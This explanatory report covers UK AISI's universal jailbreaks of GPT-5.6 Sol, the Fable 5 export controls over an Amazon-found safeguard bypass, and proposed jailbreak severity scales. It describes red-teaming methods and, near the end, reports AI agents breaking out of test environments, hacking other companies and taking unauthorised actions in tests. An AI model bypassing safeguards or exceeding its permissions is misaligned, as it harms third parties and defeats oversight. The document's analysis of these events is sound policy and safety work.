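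Much of the disagreement is about how quickly attackers can find jailbreaks compared with how quickly OpenAI can fix them. Suppose an attacker needs two days to find a new jailbreak and OpenAI needs a week to discover and fix it. An attacker who keeps searching will almost always have one that works. If the attacker needs a month and OpenAI needs a day, the attacker will have a working jailbreak only about one day in thirty. UK AISI often needed hours to find one, but it had help that a criminal would not have. OpenAI has not said how long its fixes usually take, so nobody outside the company can tell which example is closer to reality.

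Patches may also be more effective than Fort's objection suggests. A fix that matches the wording of one attack is easy to get around, but a change to the safety reasoner's policy, or new training examples for a classifier, could stop many related attacks at once. UK AISI's testers kept succeeding, so OpenAI's fixes never generalised far enough to stop them, but the fixes could still have made each round harder. A steady rise in the time per jailbreak, say from three hours to thirty, would have been progress by OpenAI's own standard, but OpenAI gives no breakdown by round.

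On the public evidence, Fort's objection is stronger than OpenAI's reply. UK AISI expected testers to find more jailbreaks like the ones it had reported, and the parts of the defence that might compensate for them have the least published evidence.

### Changes after the launch

OpenAI has added one entry on security testing to the card since July. The entry, dated 3 August, describes GPT-Red, an automated attacker that learns by playing against the models it attacks. GPT-Red is particularly good at prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions, for example in a web page the model reads, that override the ones the model is supposed to follow. The attacker controls only a single message in these tests, so they show little about whether someone could use a jailbreak to get Sol through a long hacking task. OpenAI does not connect the tests with UK AISI.

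Three days later, OpenAI released updated versions of Sol and Luna in ChatGPT and kept the July safeguards. It kept the July version of Sol in ChatGPT Work and in its coding tool, Codex. On the cyber refusal tests, the new Sol scored 99.9% on production data, up from 98.1%, and 98.2% on synthetic data, down from 99.8%. OpenAI ran its August safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, which may explain some of the difference.

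GPT-6 Astra brought a clearer improvement. In September, OpenAI reported that Astra was "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT‑5.6 Sol", including over longer tasks, and attributed this to new training techniques. Sol's training had not produced a similar gain over GPT-5.5.

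## How the limited preview worked and why it ended

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. That day its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted what he called bad news: at the US government's request, the company was starting with a limited preview "instead of the open access launch we were planning on". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes his post and reports that the request delayed the public release by 13 days.

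UK AISI's finding probably had little effect on the length of the delay. Altman had predicted before the preview began that it would last about two weeks, and no public evidence shows that the American officials reviewing the model knew about the jailbreaks. The review was private, however, so they may have known.

### Who asked for the preview

Two White House offices made the request: the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director. They wanted the limit in place while the administration built a framework for testing new models, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

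Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, discussed the model with Altman on 24 June. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

Officials already knew the model fairly well by then. OpenAI staff had been previewing it to government agencies for about a month, including when Altman visited Washington in early June, according to Newsquawk's *Trump Administration asks OpenAI to stagger release of new model*, a summary of The Information's report.

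Axios's source said the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, comparing it to Anthropic's most powerful models. The administration wanted companies to have adequate safeguards for models this strong, the source added. The source did not mention any jailbreak of GPT-5.6, but officials who cared about safeguards would obviously have been interested in UK AISI's results.

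### Who got in, and how

The preview began with about 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026), which cited Bloomberg's reporting on details that OpenAI had shared with employees. OpenAI did not name the partners in its announcement. They could use the models through Codex, Amazon's cloud platform Bedrock, or OpenAI's API, which lets developers build the models into their own software. People who used only ChatGPT did not yet have access.

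OpenAI executives said in a briefing that the company planned to add more customers the following week, including some international partners, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. It is unclear how many the company added. Quartz still put the total at roughly 20 on 9 July, but it may have been repeating the initial figure.

*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the government-approved organisations could also use versions with relaxed safeguards. Some partners may therefore have had fewer restrictions than the public has now. A jailbreak would have given those organisations less than it would give ordinary users, who are refused some of the help the organisations could already get.

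The preview also limited the danger from any jailbreak, because an attacker needed access through one of a few organisations whose names the government had. The public release removed that protection, so if American officials knew about UK AISI's finding, it should have mattered most to them when they decided whether they were comfortable with a wider launch.

OpenAI said people would spend two more weeks red-teaming its safeguards before the launch, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*.

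### How the preview ended

On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had approved a broad launch by OpenAI. Late that night, OpenAI announced that all three models would be available on Thursday, 9 July. The decision followed further testing by CAISI and meetings between the company and government officials, according to Axios' *Scoop*. OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions.

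Altman gave a few more details on CNBC on launch day. He described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Federal reviewers flagged concerns for OpenAI to resolve, Quartz reported. OpenAI made "many changes" during these discussions, Altman said, but he did not say what they were, according to Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*

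CAISI's part in this is especially hard to assess because neither Axios nor Quartz reports what CAISI tested or found. It may have measured the model's hacking ability, attacked the safeguards, or both. If it attacked the safeguards, it may have found universal jailbreaks of its own, and American officials would then have learned little from the UK result.

### Did OpenAI need the government's approval?

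OpenAI and the White House described the government's role in quite different ways.

| Speaker | Date | Description of the government's role |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, in a memo to staff | 25 June | "approving access customer by customer" |
| OpenAI, in its public announcement | 26 June | Partners' participation "has been shared with the government" |
| White House official | 7 July | "No such permission is required or granted" |

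According to Altman's memo, which The Information reported, the government could apparently turn down a customer for the preview. The public announcement described the government only as having received a list of names.

OpenAI's executives gave reporters a version somewhere in between. They said the company sent the government a list and got feedback on it, but they could not explain how the White House made its decisions. This is compatible with Altman's memo if OpenAI always followed the feedback. Neither side has published an example of the government objecting to a customer, which would help show whether the feedback amounted to a veto. Altman's memo is probably the better guide to how the process worked, since he was explaining it to the staff who had to operate it.

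The White House official was responding to a different claim, that the administration had cleared the public release. The official said that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies" and that any tests or meetings with government experts were voluntary. This conflicts with OpenAI's statement, reported by Smillie, that it had received a green light for the launch from US government leadership. It is also hard to reconcile with Altman's memo, since "scope" presumably includes which customers get a model.

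Both sides could be right if they meant different things by "permission". OpenAI may have had no legal duty to wait but still thought it unwise to launch without the government's agreement. Two weeks before the preview, the Commerce Department had used export controls against Anthropic, which then took two models offline.

The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that this precedent made the system "voluntary" in name only. Its argument about incentives is convincing, because any developer could see what might happen to a company the government distrusted, but the think tank has no direct evidence of OpenAI's reasoning. OpenAI said the preview offered "the strongest path to broader availability", which a company might say whether it felt threatened or wanted a good relationship with the government.

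Other critics objected to how improvised the process was. Roytburg and Nolan report that Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the government's recent use of its existing powers "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, also thought an informal licensing system had emerged, without consistent rules or transparency. The practical worry is that a company has nothing to appeal against if the government has published no criteria and denies having made a decision.

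OpenAI shared some of this discomfort, saying that government access of this kind should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, including people defending computer systems. It wanted a repeatable process, which officials were supposed to be designing under an executive order.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. PBS reported that he had refused to sign an earlier version on 21 May, telling reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead in AI. OpenAI said within days that it would comply with the order, according to *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026).

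The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design a classified way to measure models' advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects sensitive government networks, decides which models qualify, in consultation with other officials.

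By the same deadline, officials had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer would be able to:

- ask whether a model under development counts as covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose those partners.

Under the order, the 30 days come before a model is released to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as a review before public release. The order doesn't limit how long those partners can have a model before everyone else. GPT-5.6 went through a similar sequence before the framework existed. Government agencies previewed it for about a month, and then selected partners had it for 13 days. It is unclear whether agencies could test the model freely throughout that month.

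The order provides for the government and developers to choose early partners together, so The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) is only partly right to call the government-managed list a step beyond the order. But officials asked OpenAI to limit its launch five weeks before the framework was due, and Altman's memo describes government approval, which goes further than a joint choice.

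The White House official cited the order as barring any mandatory licensing, but its wording is narrower. Nothing in the section on frontier models "shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The order therefore gives officials no new power to license models, but it doesn't stop them from using their powers under other laws, which a separate clause preserves. The Commerce Department issued its directive to Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

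The order's threshold depends on a model's capabilities, not the strength of its safeguards, so UK AISI's finding would have had no direct bearing on whether GPT-5.6 Sol counted as a covered model. Officials with early access to a model could still test its safeguards, but the order does not direct them to.

### What became of the framework

The White House said on 3 August that the framework "was complete by the deadline", The Next Web reported. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The next day, officials met a larger group of companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, to go over the proposal. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration had no plans to publish it.

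CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released the framework, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found the same on 13 October.

The framework reportedly applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). A person familiar with the government's briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework.

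Developers can submit a model for up to 30 days before release. Officials from across the administration conduct the review, with no single agency in charge. During that time, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and the developer's employees may have only limited access.

The government reportedly wants versions as close to launch-ready as possible. That would help with finding jailbreaks, because companies keep changing their safeguards until launch, and a result from an early version may soon be out of date. Because of such changes, UK AISI had to attack several successive versions of Sol's safeguards. But none of the reported terms require the American reviewers to look for jailbreaks.

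The secrecy drew criticism from people with otherwise different concerns. Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, objected that "secret, voluntary rules" were no way to regulate such an important technology, Forlini reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington nonprofit, argued that a rulebook meant to protect the public does not work if only the companies know its contents. Smaller and open-source developers worried that customers would prefer "government-approved" closed models, according to Nolan.

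Conner also asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose the early access that allowed it to find the jailbreaks in Sol.

Altman expected the government's review of OpenAI's next model to be "much smoother". There appears to be no public report of the government asking OpenAI to limit a later model, including GPT-6 Astra, to an approved list of customers. Other companies were also giving officials early access. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, Forlini notes.

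The government may still be delaying releases, even though there has not been another public preview. In June, OpenAI had to explain why most of its customers could not use a model it had just announced. But under the framework, a company can submit a model before announcing it, so outsiders may never learn of a delay.

### Did the jailbreaks change the length of the preview?

The preview lasted 13 days, no longer than planned, so UK AISI's finding probably did not delay the launch. On 25 June, Altman hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later", and the next day OpenAI told reporters that human red-teaming would continue for two more weeks.

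This evidence would be weaker if the original estimate already allowed for UK AISI's work. The institute may have found its first jailbreaks before 25 June, and Altman may have expected repairs to take about two weeks. But he also said that OpenAI had been planning an open launch on 26 June, so it was probably not waiting for two weeks of repairs. Fixing the jailbreaks may still have added several days while the rest of the review went faster than expected, but nobody involved has said so.

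It is harder to see how the finding could have shortened the preview. OpenAI might have somewhat reassured American officials by telling them that a friendly government's experts had attacked the system and that the company was fixing what they found. On launch day, Altman said that companies seeking broad access for powerful models need "to be able to be confident" in their safety claims. But UK AISI had succeeded in every round and expected to find more jailbreaks, so a careful official might well have found the news worrying instead.

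Either effect would require that American officials knew about the finding or that OpenAI changed its schedule because of it. There is no public evidence of either condition. In its account of the jailbreaks, OpenAI describes only its exchange with UK AISI. Axios's sources discussed CAISI's testing but not the British work, and Altman did not specify what concerns federal reviewers had raised.

*Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the security-research project disclose.io, comes closest to addressing the question. It states that UK AISI had privileged access to the model but CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, did not. CISA is a different body from CAISI, which did test the model. An agency could also have learned the results without its own access. The newsletter's headline mentions the public launch and reports that UK AISI found the jailbreaks "within hours", which could mislead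 readers about the order of events, since UK AISI had found them before the launch.

Even so, some American officials had probably heard about the jailbreaks. CAISI and UK AISI work together closely enough to have published a joint assessment of Kimi K3. OpenAI's experts were in Washington to answer questions about the model, and officials were interested in its safeguards. OpenAI also had a practical reason to tell them, because it was about to publish the finding in the system card, and officials who had just endorsed the launch would have been unhappy to learn of it there. None of this is evidence that the information affected any decision.

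The case of GPT-5.5 suggests that finding a universal jailbreak was not enough to make the US government restrict a model. The Decoder reported that UK AISI had found one in GPT-5.5 too. If Axios is right that the GPT-5.6 request was the first of its kind, the government made no such request before GPT-5.5 launched. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-5.5 was less capable and came out before the executive order and the action against Anthropic. Officials may have been more worried about jailbreaks by late June.

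The finding could also have affected what OpenAI worked on during the preview without affecting how long the preview lasted. Some of the "many changes" Altman mentioned may have been fixes for UK AISI's jailbreaks, especially if CAISI or other reviewers raised similar problems. Altman linked the changes to the talks in Washington, while OpenAI's system card links its fixes to UK AISI's reports. The changes and fixes could overlap, but there is no public list of the changes to check.

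An effect in the other direction is more plausible. The preview gave OpenAI and outside testers 13 more days than the original plan allowed, and UK AISI may have used some of that time for further rounds. The model might have launched with fewer of the jailbreaks fixed if OpenAI had opened it to everyone on 26 June.

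## How the US treated Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 over a jailbreak that Anthropic called narrow. OpenAI put GPT-5.6 Sol on general release the same day it disclosed universal jailbreaks in the model. No export control on it has been publicly reported.

No official has publicly explained why the US treated the two models differently. The explanation that best fits what officials said in June is that they wanted Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, whereas OpenAI was already holding Sol back and working on fixes. Hostility towards Anthropic and fear of its more capable model may also have mattered.

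### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who says Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and met no objection.

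Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon notified Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about another subject, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

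At 1 p.m. on 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company. The formal directive from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get government approval before offering either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, including its own employees. The directive covered foreign nationals inside the US because the government counts giving them controlled technology as an export, wherever they are. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone.

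The directive gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers not designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

### How Anthropic got the controls lifted

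Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a set of US organisations, while Fable 5 stayed offline. That order makes sense if officials cared most about who could use the model. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 began the same day and also relied on restricting who could use it.

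The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had worked with the government on a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, a less capable model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The 99% figure has the same weakness as OpenAI's zero on CyberGym, because both measure a fix only against the attack that prompted it. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than before.

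Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has not published this assessment. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the Commerce Department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that the department had treated as a national security problem.

Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. According to the Center for AI Safety, a letter from Lutnick recorded the company's agreement to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate on future releases. It is unclear whether the classifier would have been enough without these promises.

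Lutnick confirmed on X that the controls had ended, as Bove (2026) reported. He wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". A week later, a White House official said that companies needed no permission to release a model, which is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's use of "approve".

### Did Anthropic refuse to fix the flaw?

David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, gave the administration's account on 13 June. He said the government had warned Anthropic that someone had broken through the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted model, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable 5. Tom's Hardware reported that, according to Sacks, the administration had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic patched the jailbreak. A source familiar with the government's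 thinking told Axios that the controls "would have never happened" if Anthropic had taken the report seriously.

In its 12 June statement, Anthropic said the government had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. The company said the demonstration it had reviewed exposed minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass. It therefore saw no reason to recall a product it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

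Both sides agree that Anthropic knew of the concern before the directive arrived and kept the models online, but they disagree about how much warning it had. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company, while a source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the ultimatum came without any earlier sign of a national security concern. If Anthropic had only 90 minutes to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, it had little chance of fixing it. The eventual fix involved training a new classifier, and the controls lasted 18 days.

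Anthropic later published more support for its claim about other models. In its tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. This evidence comes from the company under investigation, but it is specific enough for others with the Amazon report to check. Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned the exploit code, so it made the finding look slightly milder than the later account did.

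About 100 cybersecurity professionals made a similar argument in an open letter calling for an end to the controls. According to *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026), they accepted that Mythos-class models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but denied that the models were "uniquely good". The signatories had experience with other models, though few if any had seen the Amazon report.

An administration official gave Axios a different reason for singling out Anthropic. The official said other models did not pass the bar Mythos had set, so the administration did not see them as national security threats. On this view, the danger was what Fable 5 might do if someone got further past its safeguards. Nothing published about Amazon's report suggests the researchers got that far. The dispute was therefore partly about whether to judge a jailbreak by what it has already produced or by the abilities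 of the model behind the safeguards.

### Katie Moussouris's reading of the report

Anthropic shared the Amazon report with Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security and a member of a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. Moussouris argues in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers had asked for ordinary defensive work and that the result was "not a guardrail bypass". Producing scripts from the model's answers took several manual steps. She told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic was not paying her and that she had seen "the model working as intended" (quoted in Willison 2026).

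Anthropic did call the technique a bypass, but said it reached only the "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that Fable 5 blocks as a precaution. Anthropic's description seems more accurate than Moussouris's, since the model gave help that its safeguards were supposed to block. The two accounts agree about harm, which was Moussouris's main point.

She also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. The new classifier's success against Amazon's technique counts against the first prediction, while the extra blocking of harmless requests supports the second. After Fable 5 returned, Moussouris still complained about "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

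Her reading deserves considerable weight because she had seen the evidence and most commentators had not. But Anthropic chose her to review it, which is a reason for caution.

### The two cases compared

| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Who found the jailbreak | Amazon's researchers | UK AISI |
| Access | No reported inside view of the safeguards | Grey-box, including live classifier labels and the monitor's reasoning |
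| How general it was | Narrow, according to Anthropic | Universal within hacking |
| What it unlocked | Finding vulnerabilities, plus one demonstration of an exploit | Many kinds of prohibited help, in some cases including long agentic tasks |
| Was the model public? | Yes, for two days when officials heard | No, though public release came on the day of disclosure |
| Company's response | Disputed the severity, then added a classifier | Worked to reproduce and mitigate the reported jailbreaks |
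| US government's action | Export controls for 18 days | Asked for a limited preview before the finding was public; no known export control |

The day after Sol's launch, *Fortune* argued that the jailbreaks found in Sol appeared "at least as severe" as the one that led to the Fable 5 controls. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Jailbreaks to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 unlock dangerous cyber capabilities, U.K. agency finds* that both cases involved abilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities, that the developers had meant to keep from ordinary users.

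Judging by the published descriptions, this is an understatement. UK AISI's jailbreaks were universal, whereas Amazon's technique mostly produced a list of flaws that weaker models could also find. However, Amazon's technique may have been much easier for an ordinary user to repeat, because nothing published suggests that the researchers needed to see inside the safeguards.

UK AISI had also tested Fable 5. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites Anthropic's model card for the results. The institute developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to multi-turn agentic work within days. Anthropic said on 12 June, and again on 30 June, that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for the model. UK AISI often needed only hours to develop universal jailbreaks for Sol,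 so Fable 5 was probably harder to break. The comparison is rough, since Anthropic may have given the testers a different view of its safeguards than OpenAI did.

If American officials knew about the institute's jailbreak of Fable 5, they did not treat it as a reason to stop the launch. They acted after Amazon and other companies called them. There is no public evidence that a finding by UK AISI led the US government to restrict Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

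### Proposals for grading jailbreaks by severity

Officials and Anthropic had no agreed scale for settling their dispute in June. A source familiar with the dispute told Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) that a framework for assessing severity might have prevented the controls. A Biden-era executive order had required companies to share safety test results, including whether people could bypass their models' safeguards, but President Trump scrapped that requirement.

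CNAS proposed a scale on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. It would assess a jailbreak by:

- universality, meaning how many requests and subject areas it works on;
- depth, from a single exchange up to long agentic work;
- unlocks, meaning how dangerous the resulting help is;
- diffusion, meaning how many people can obtain or reproduce it.

CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a permanent process for applying this scale. They would reproduce each reported attack, try variants, and test it on other companies' models before choosing a response. Responses could range from a patch to cutting off public access. Testing other models would have been especially useful in June, because officials could have checked Anthropic's main claim themselves.

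Sol's jailbreaks would score high on depth and fairly high on universality, because they worked on many requests, though only within hacking. They would score low on diffusion as long as UK AISI kept the techniques private. Amazon's jailbreak looks less serious on universality and on what it unlocked, but more serious on diffusion, because descriptions of it had reached the press.

Anthropic had published an early draft of its own Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale by 3 July, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. The company had been working on the idea with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft runs from CJS-0 for informational findings to CJS-4 for critical ones, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

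Assessors first score capability gain, which is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. If that score is zero, they rate the jailbreak CJS-0 and stop. Otherwise they add scores for the breadth of the gain, the ease of turning it into an attack, and the ease of obtaining the technique. The total sets a minimum level, which they can raise.

One of Anthropic's examples shows how much the rating depends on the date. In it, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software, in December 2021, and Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found it then. That would be serious, but the same output today would rate CJS-0 because every scanner can detect the flaw.

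By this standard, Amazon's jailbreak would also be CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests of other models were right, so Anthropic had drafted a scale that supported its side of the argument. The reasoning is sensible, because withholding help that everyone can get elsewhere does little to stop attackers. But it would not have satisfied officials worried about the further abilities that Fable 5's safeguards were meant to block.

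Sol's jailbreaks would probably rate higher, since they had great breadth and Sol was probably better at hacking than GPT-5.5. UK AISI and OpenAI haven't published enough to work out their exact level. Under the draft, a technique also scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. This is a weakness here because UK AISI expected further testing to turn up similar jailbreaks, so a criminal might find one without a leak. Assessors could raise the final level to allow for this, but the draft leaves that to their judgement.

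Anthropic still uses the vocabulary. In a later system card, it reported finding no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. There is no public sign that the US government has adopted either scale, though its framework for testing models remains secret.

### Why was the treatment different?

The best-supported explanation for why officials left Sol alone is that OpenAI had worked on fixes for UK AISI's jailbreaks before the general release. Sacks had said that the government wanted a patch, and it lifted the controls after Anthropic produced one. Officials who applied the same test to Sol would have had less reason to intervene. But no official has said that this was the reason, or even that they knew about those jailbreaks.

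Officials cannot have been applying the strictest standard attributed to them in June. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, they had insisted that Fable 5 have guardrails nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible. Anthropic had warned that its rivals could not meet the standard behind the recall either, and that applying it to everyone would halt new releases. Sol's launch is good evidence that the government did not hold OpenAI to that standard.

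The government also had less need for export controls before Sol's launch because of the timing. Fable 5 was already in public use when officials learned of Amazon's jailbreak, so they could protect the public only by getting Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model. Sol had not yet launched, so a request to OpenAI was enough. But the timing does not explain why officials took no public action after 9 July, when anyone could read about the jailbreaks and use the model.

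There is some evidence that policy, or at least practice, changed after June. The day after the directive, an official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to the limited preview. But Trump had signed the executive order on testing models before the directive, so the move towards earlier review had already begun. The government also did not renounce export controls.

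CAISI's testing of Sol before release is a weak explanation for the difference in treatment. Anthropic says it had also worked with the US government, UK AISI and private testers on Fable 5's safeguards before launch, for thousands of hours in total, yet Fable 5 came under controls three days after launch. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI delayed its general launch until talks with officials had finished, which may have gained it some goodwill.

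UK AISI's testers had grey-box access to Sol, so ordinary users would struggle to repeat their work. That could have made the finding look less urgent, and it would be a reasonable argument for treating Sol more leniently. However, no official has mentioned the testers' access, so any suggestion that it influenced the government's decision is conjecture.

Officials may also have thought Sol was less dangerous than Anthropic's model. Kahn notes that Mythos was the first model to complete both of UK AISI's cyber ranges. Sol never completed one of them, Doing Life. The official who spoke to Axios in June had also said that other models were below Mythos's level. But that was two weeks before the preview of GPT-5.6, and by the time of the preview another source was describing the new model as "Mythos-like".

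Then there is politics. Herrera and Nolan describe months of hostility before the Fable 5 launch:

- Sacks had accused Anthropic of using fear to shape regulation in its own favour.
- The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without exemptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The administration then ordered federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk.
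- Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users after the government approved an earlier version. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China.

The last dispute concerned security as well as politics. *The Washington Post* reported that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, Amazon's jailbreak may have triggered a decision that some officials already wanted, and comparing the jailbreaks alone would not fully explain why the US treated the two models differently.

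The most direct evidence that politics affected the decision comes from one anonymous source. According to Kahn, the source told Axios that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris might have inflamed tensions and brought on the controls, because the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat". Publicly, the administration said it imposed the controls because the company refused to act.

Altman was on better terms with the White House than Amodei, and at the G7 summit in June he sat beside Trump while Amodei sat across the room. But OpenAI still faced a 13-day delay, and officials lifted the controls on Anthropic in less than three weeks despite the hostility between them. That hostility probably made the government quicker to act against Anthropic, but there is no good evidence that it decided the outcome in either case.

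### Official responses after the disclosure

No US, UK or EU minister, senior official or legislator appears to have responded publicly to the finding itself. UK AISI continued to work with OpenAI, but as part of the testing. Margaret Cunningham of Darktrace, one of *Fortune*'s outside experts, also works with part of the Commerce Department as a "specialist collaborator", according to Kahn's July article. Nothing suggests that she was speaking for the department.

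Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, told Axios that there was "far too much confusion" about how the White House vetted models. His remark appeared the day after Sol's launch but was not about the jailbreaks.

The closest thing to a response came on 3 August, when five Democratic members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to the administration about both companies. They described the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and the limited preview of GPT-5.6, but did not mention any export control on the OpenAI model. They were complaining about inconsistent restrictions, so they would almost certainly have mentioned one if they had known of it. They also did not mention UK AISI's jailbreaks.

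The senators asked how officials would distinguish between "isolated jailbreaks", flaws that a company can repair, and abilities that create unacceptable risk. They wanted officials to apply these distinctions consistently to developers with comparable models. They also asked which legal powers the government would use, how companies could appeal, and whether outside experts could take part in testing. They requested an unclassified reply within 30 days.

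The senators argued that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, thought customers chose those models mainly because they were cheap and easy to adapt, according to Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*. But he agreed that the administration's approach made matters worse.

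A week later, 29 members of the House wrote to OpenAI and 22 wrote to Anthropic, according to The Star's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). They were responding to incidents in which AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies. The letter to OpenAI cites UK AISI's work on Sol, but the cited report concerns actions the model took without authorisation during tests, not the jailbreaks.

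## Who could use which capabilities after the public release

During the preview, OpenAI limited the danger from Sol mainly by choosing who could use it. After 9 July, anyone with a ChatGPT Plus subscription could use it. It was also available through Codex, the API and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here* (2026). OpenAI now relied on limiting what each user could get the model to do, and it allowed more to people whose identity it had checked.

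An ordinary subscriber with one of UK AISI's jailbreaks could get some of the restricted help without verification.

### What each group could ask for

Ordinary users could still do a lot of security work with Sol. OpenAI allows them to use it for education, debugging, automating a company's security operations, and "human-led" work on finding flaws in code and securing applications. The monitors are supposed to step in when the model takes over the research on a large scale or starts chaining exploits. For example, a developer can ask Sol whether a particular function is unsafe, but shouldn't be able to have it search hundreds of projects for exploitable flaws.

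Someone who approves every step of a week-long search is leading it in some sense, but OpenAI does not say how much supervision makes a search human-led.

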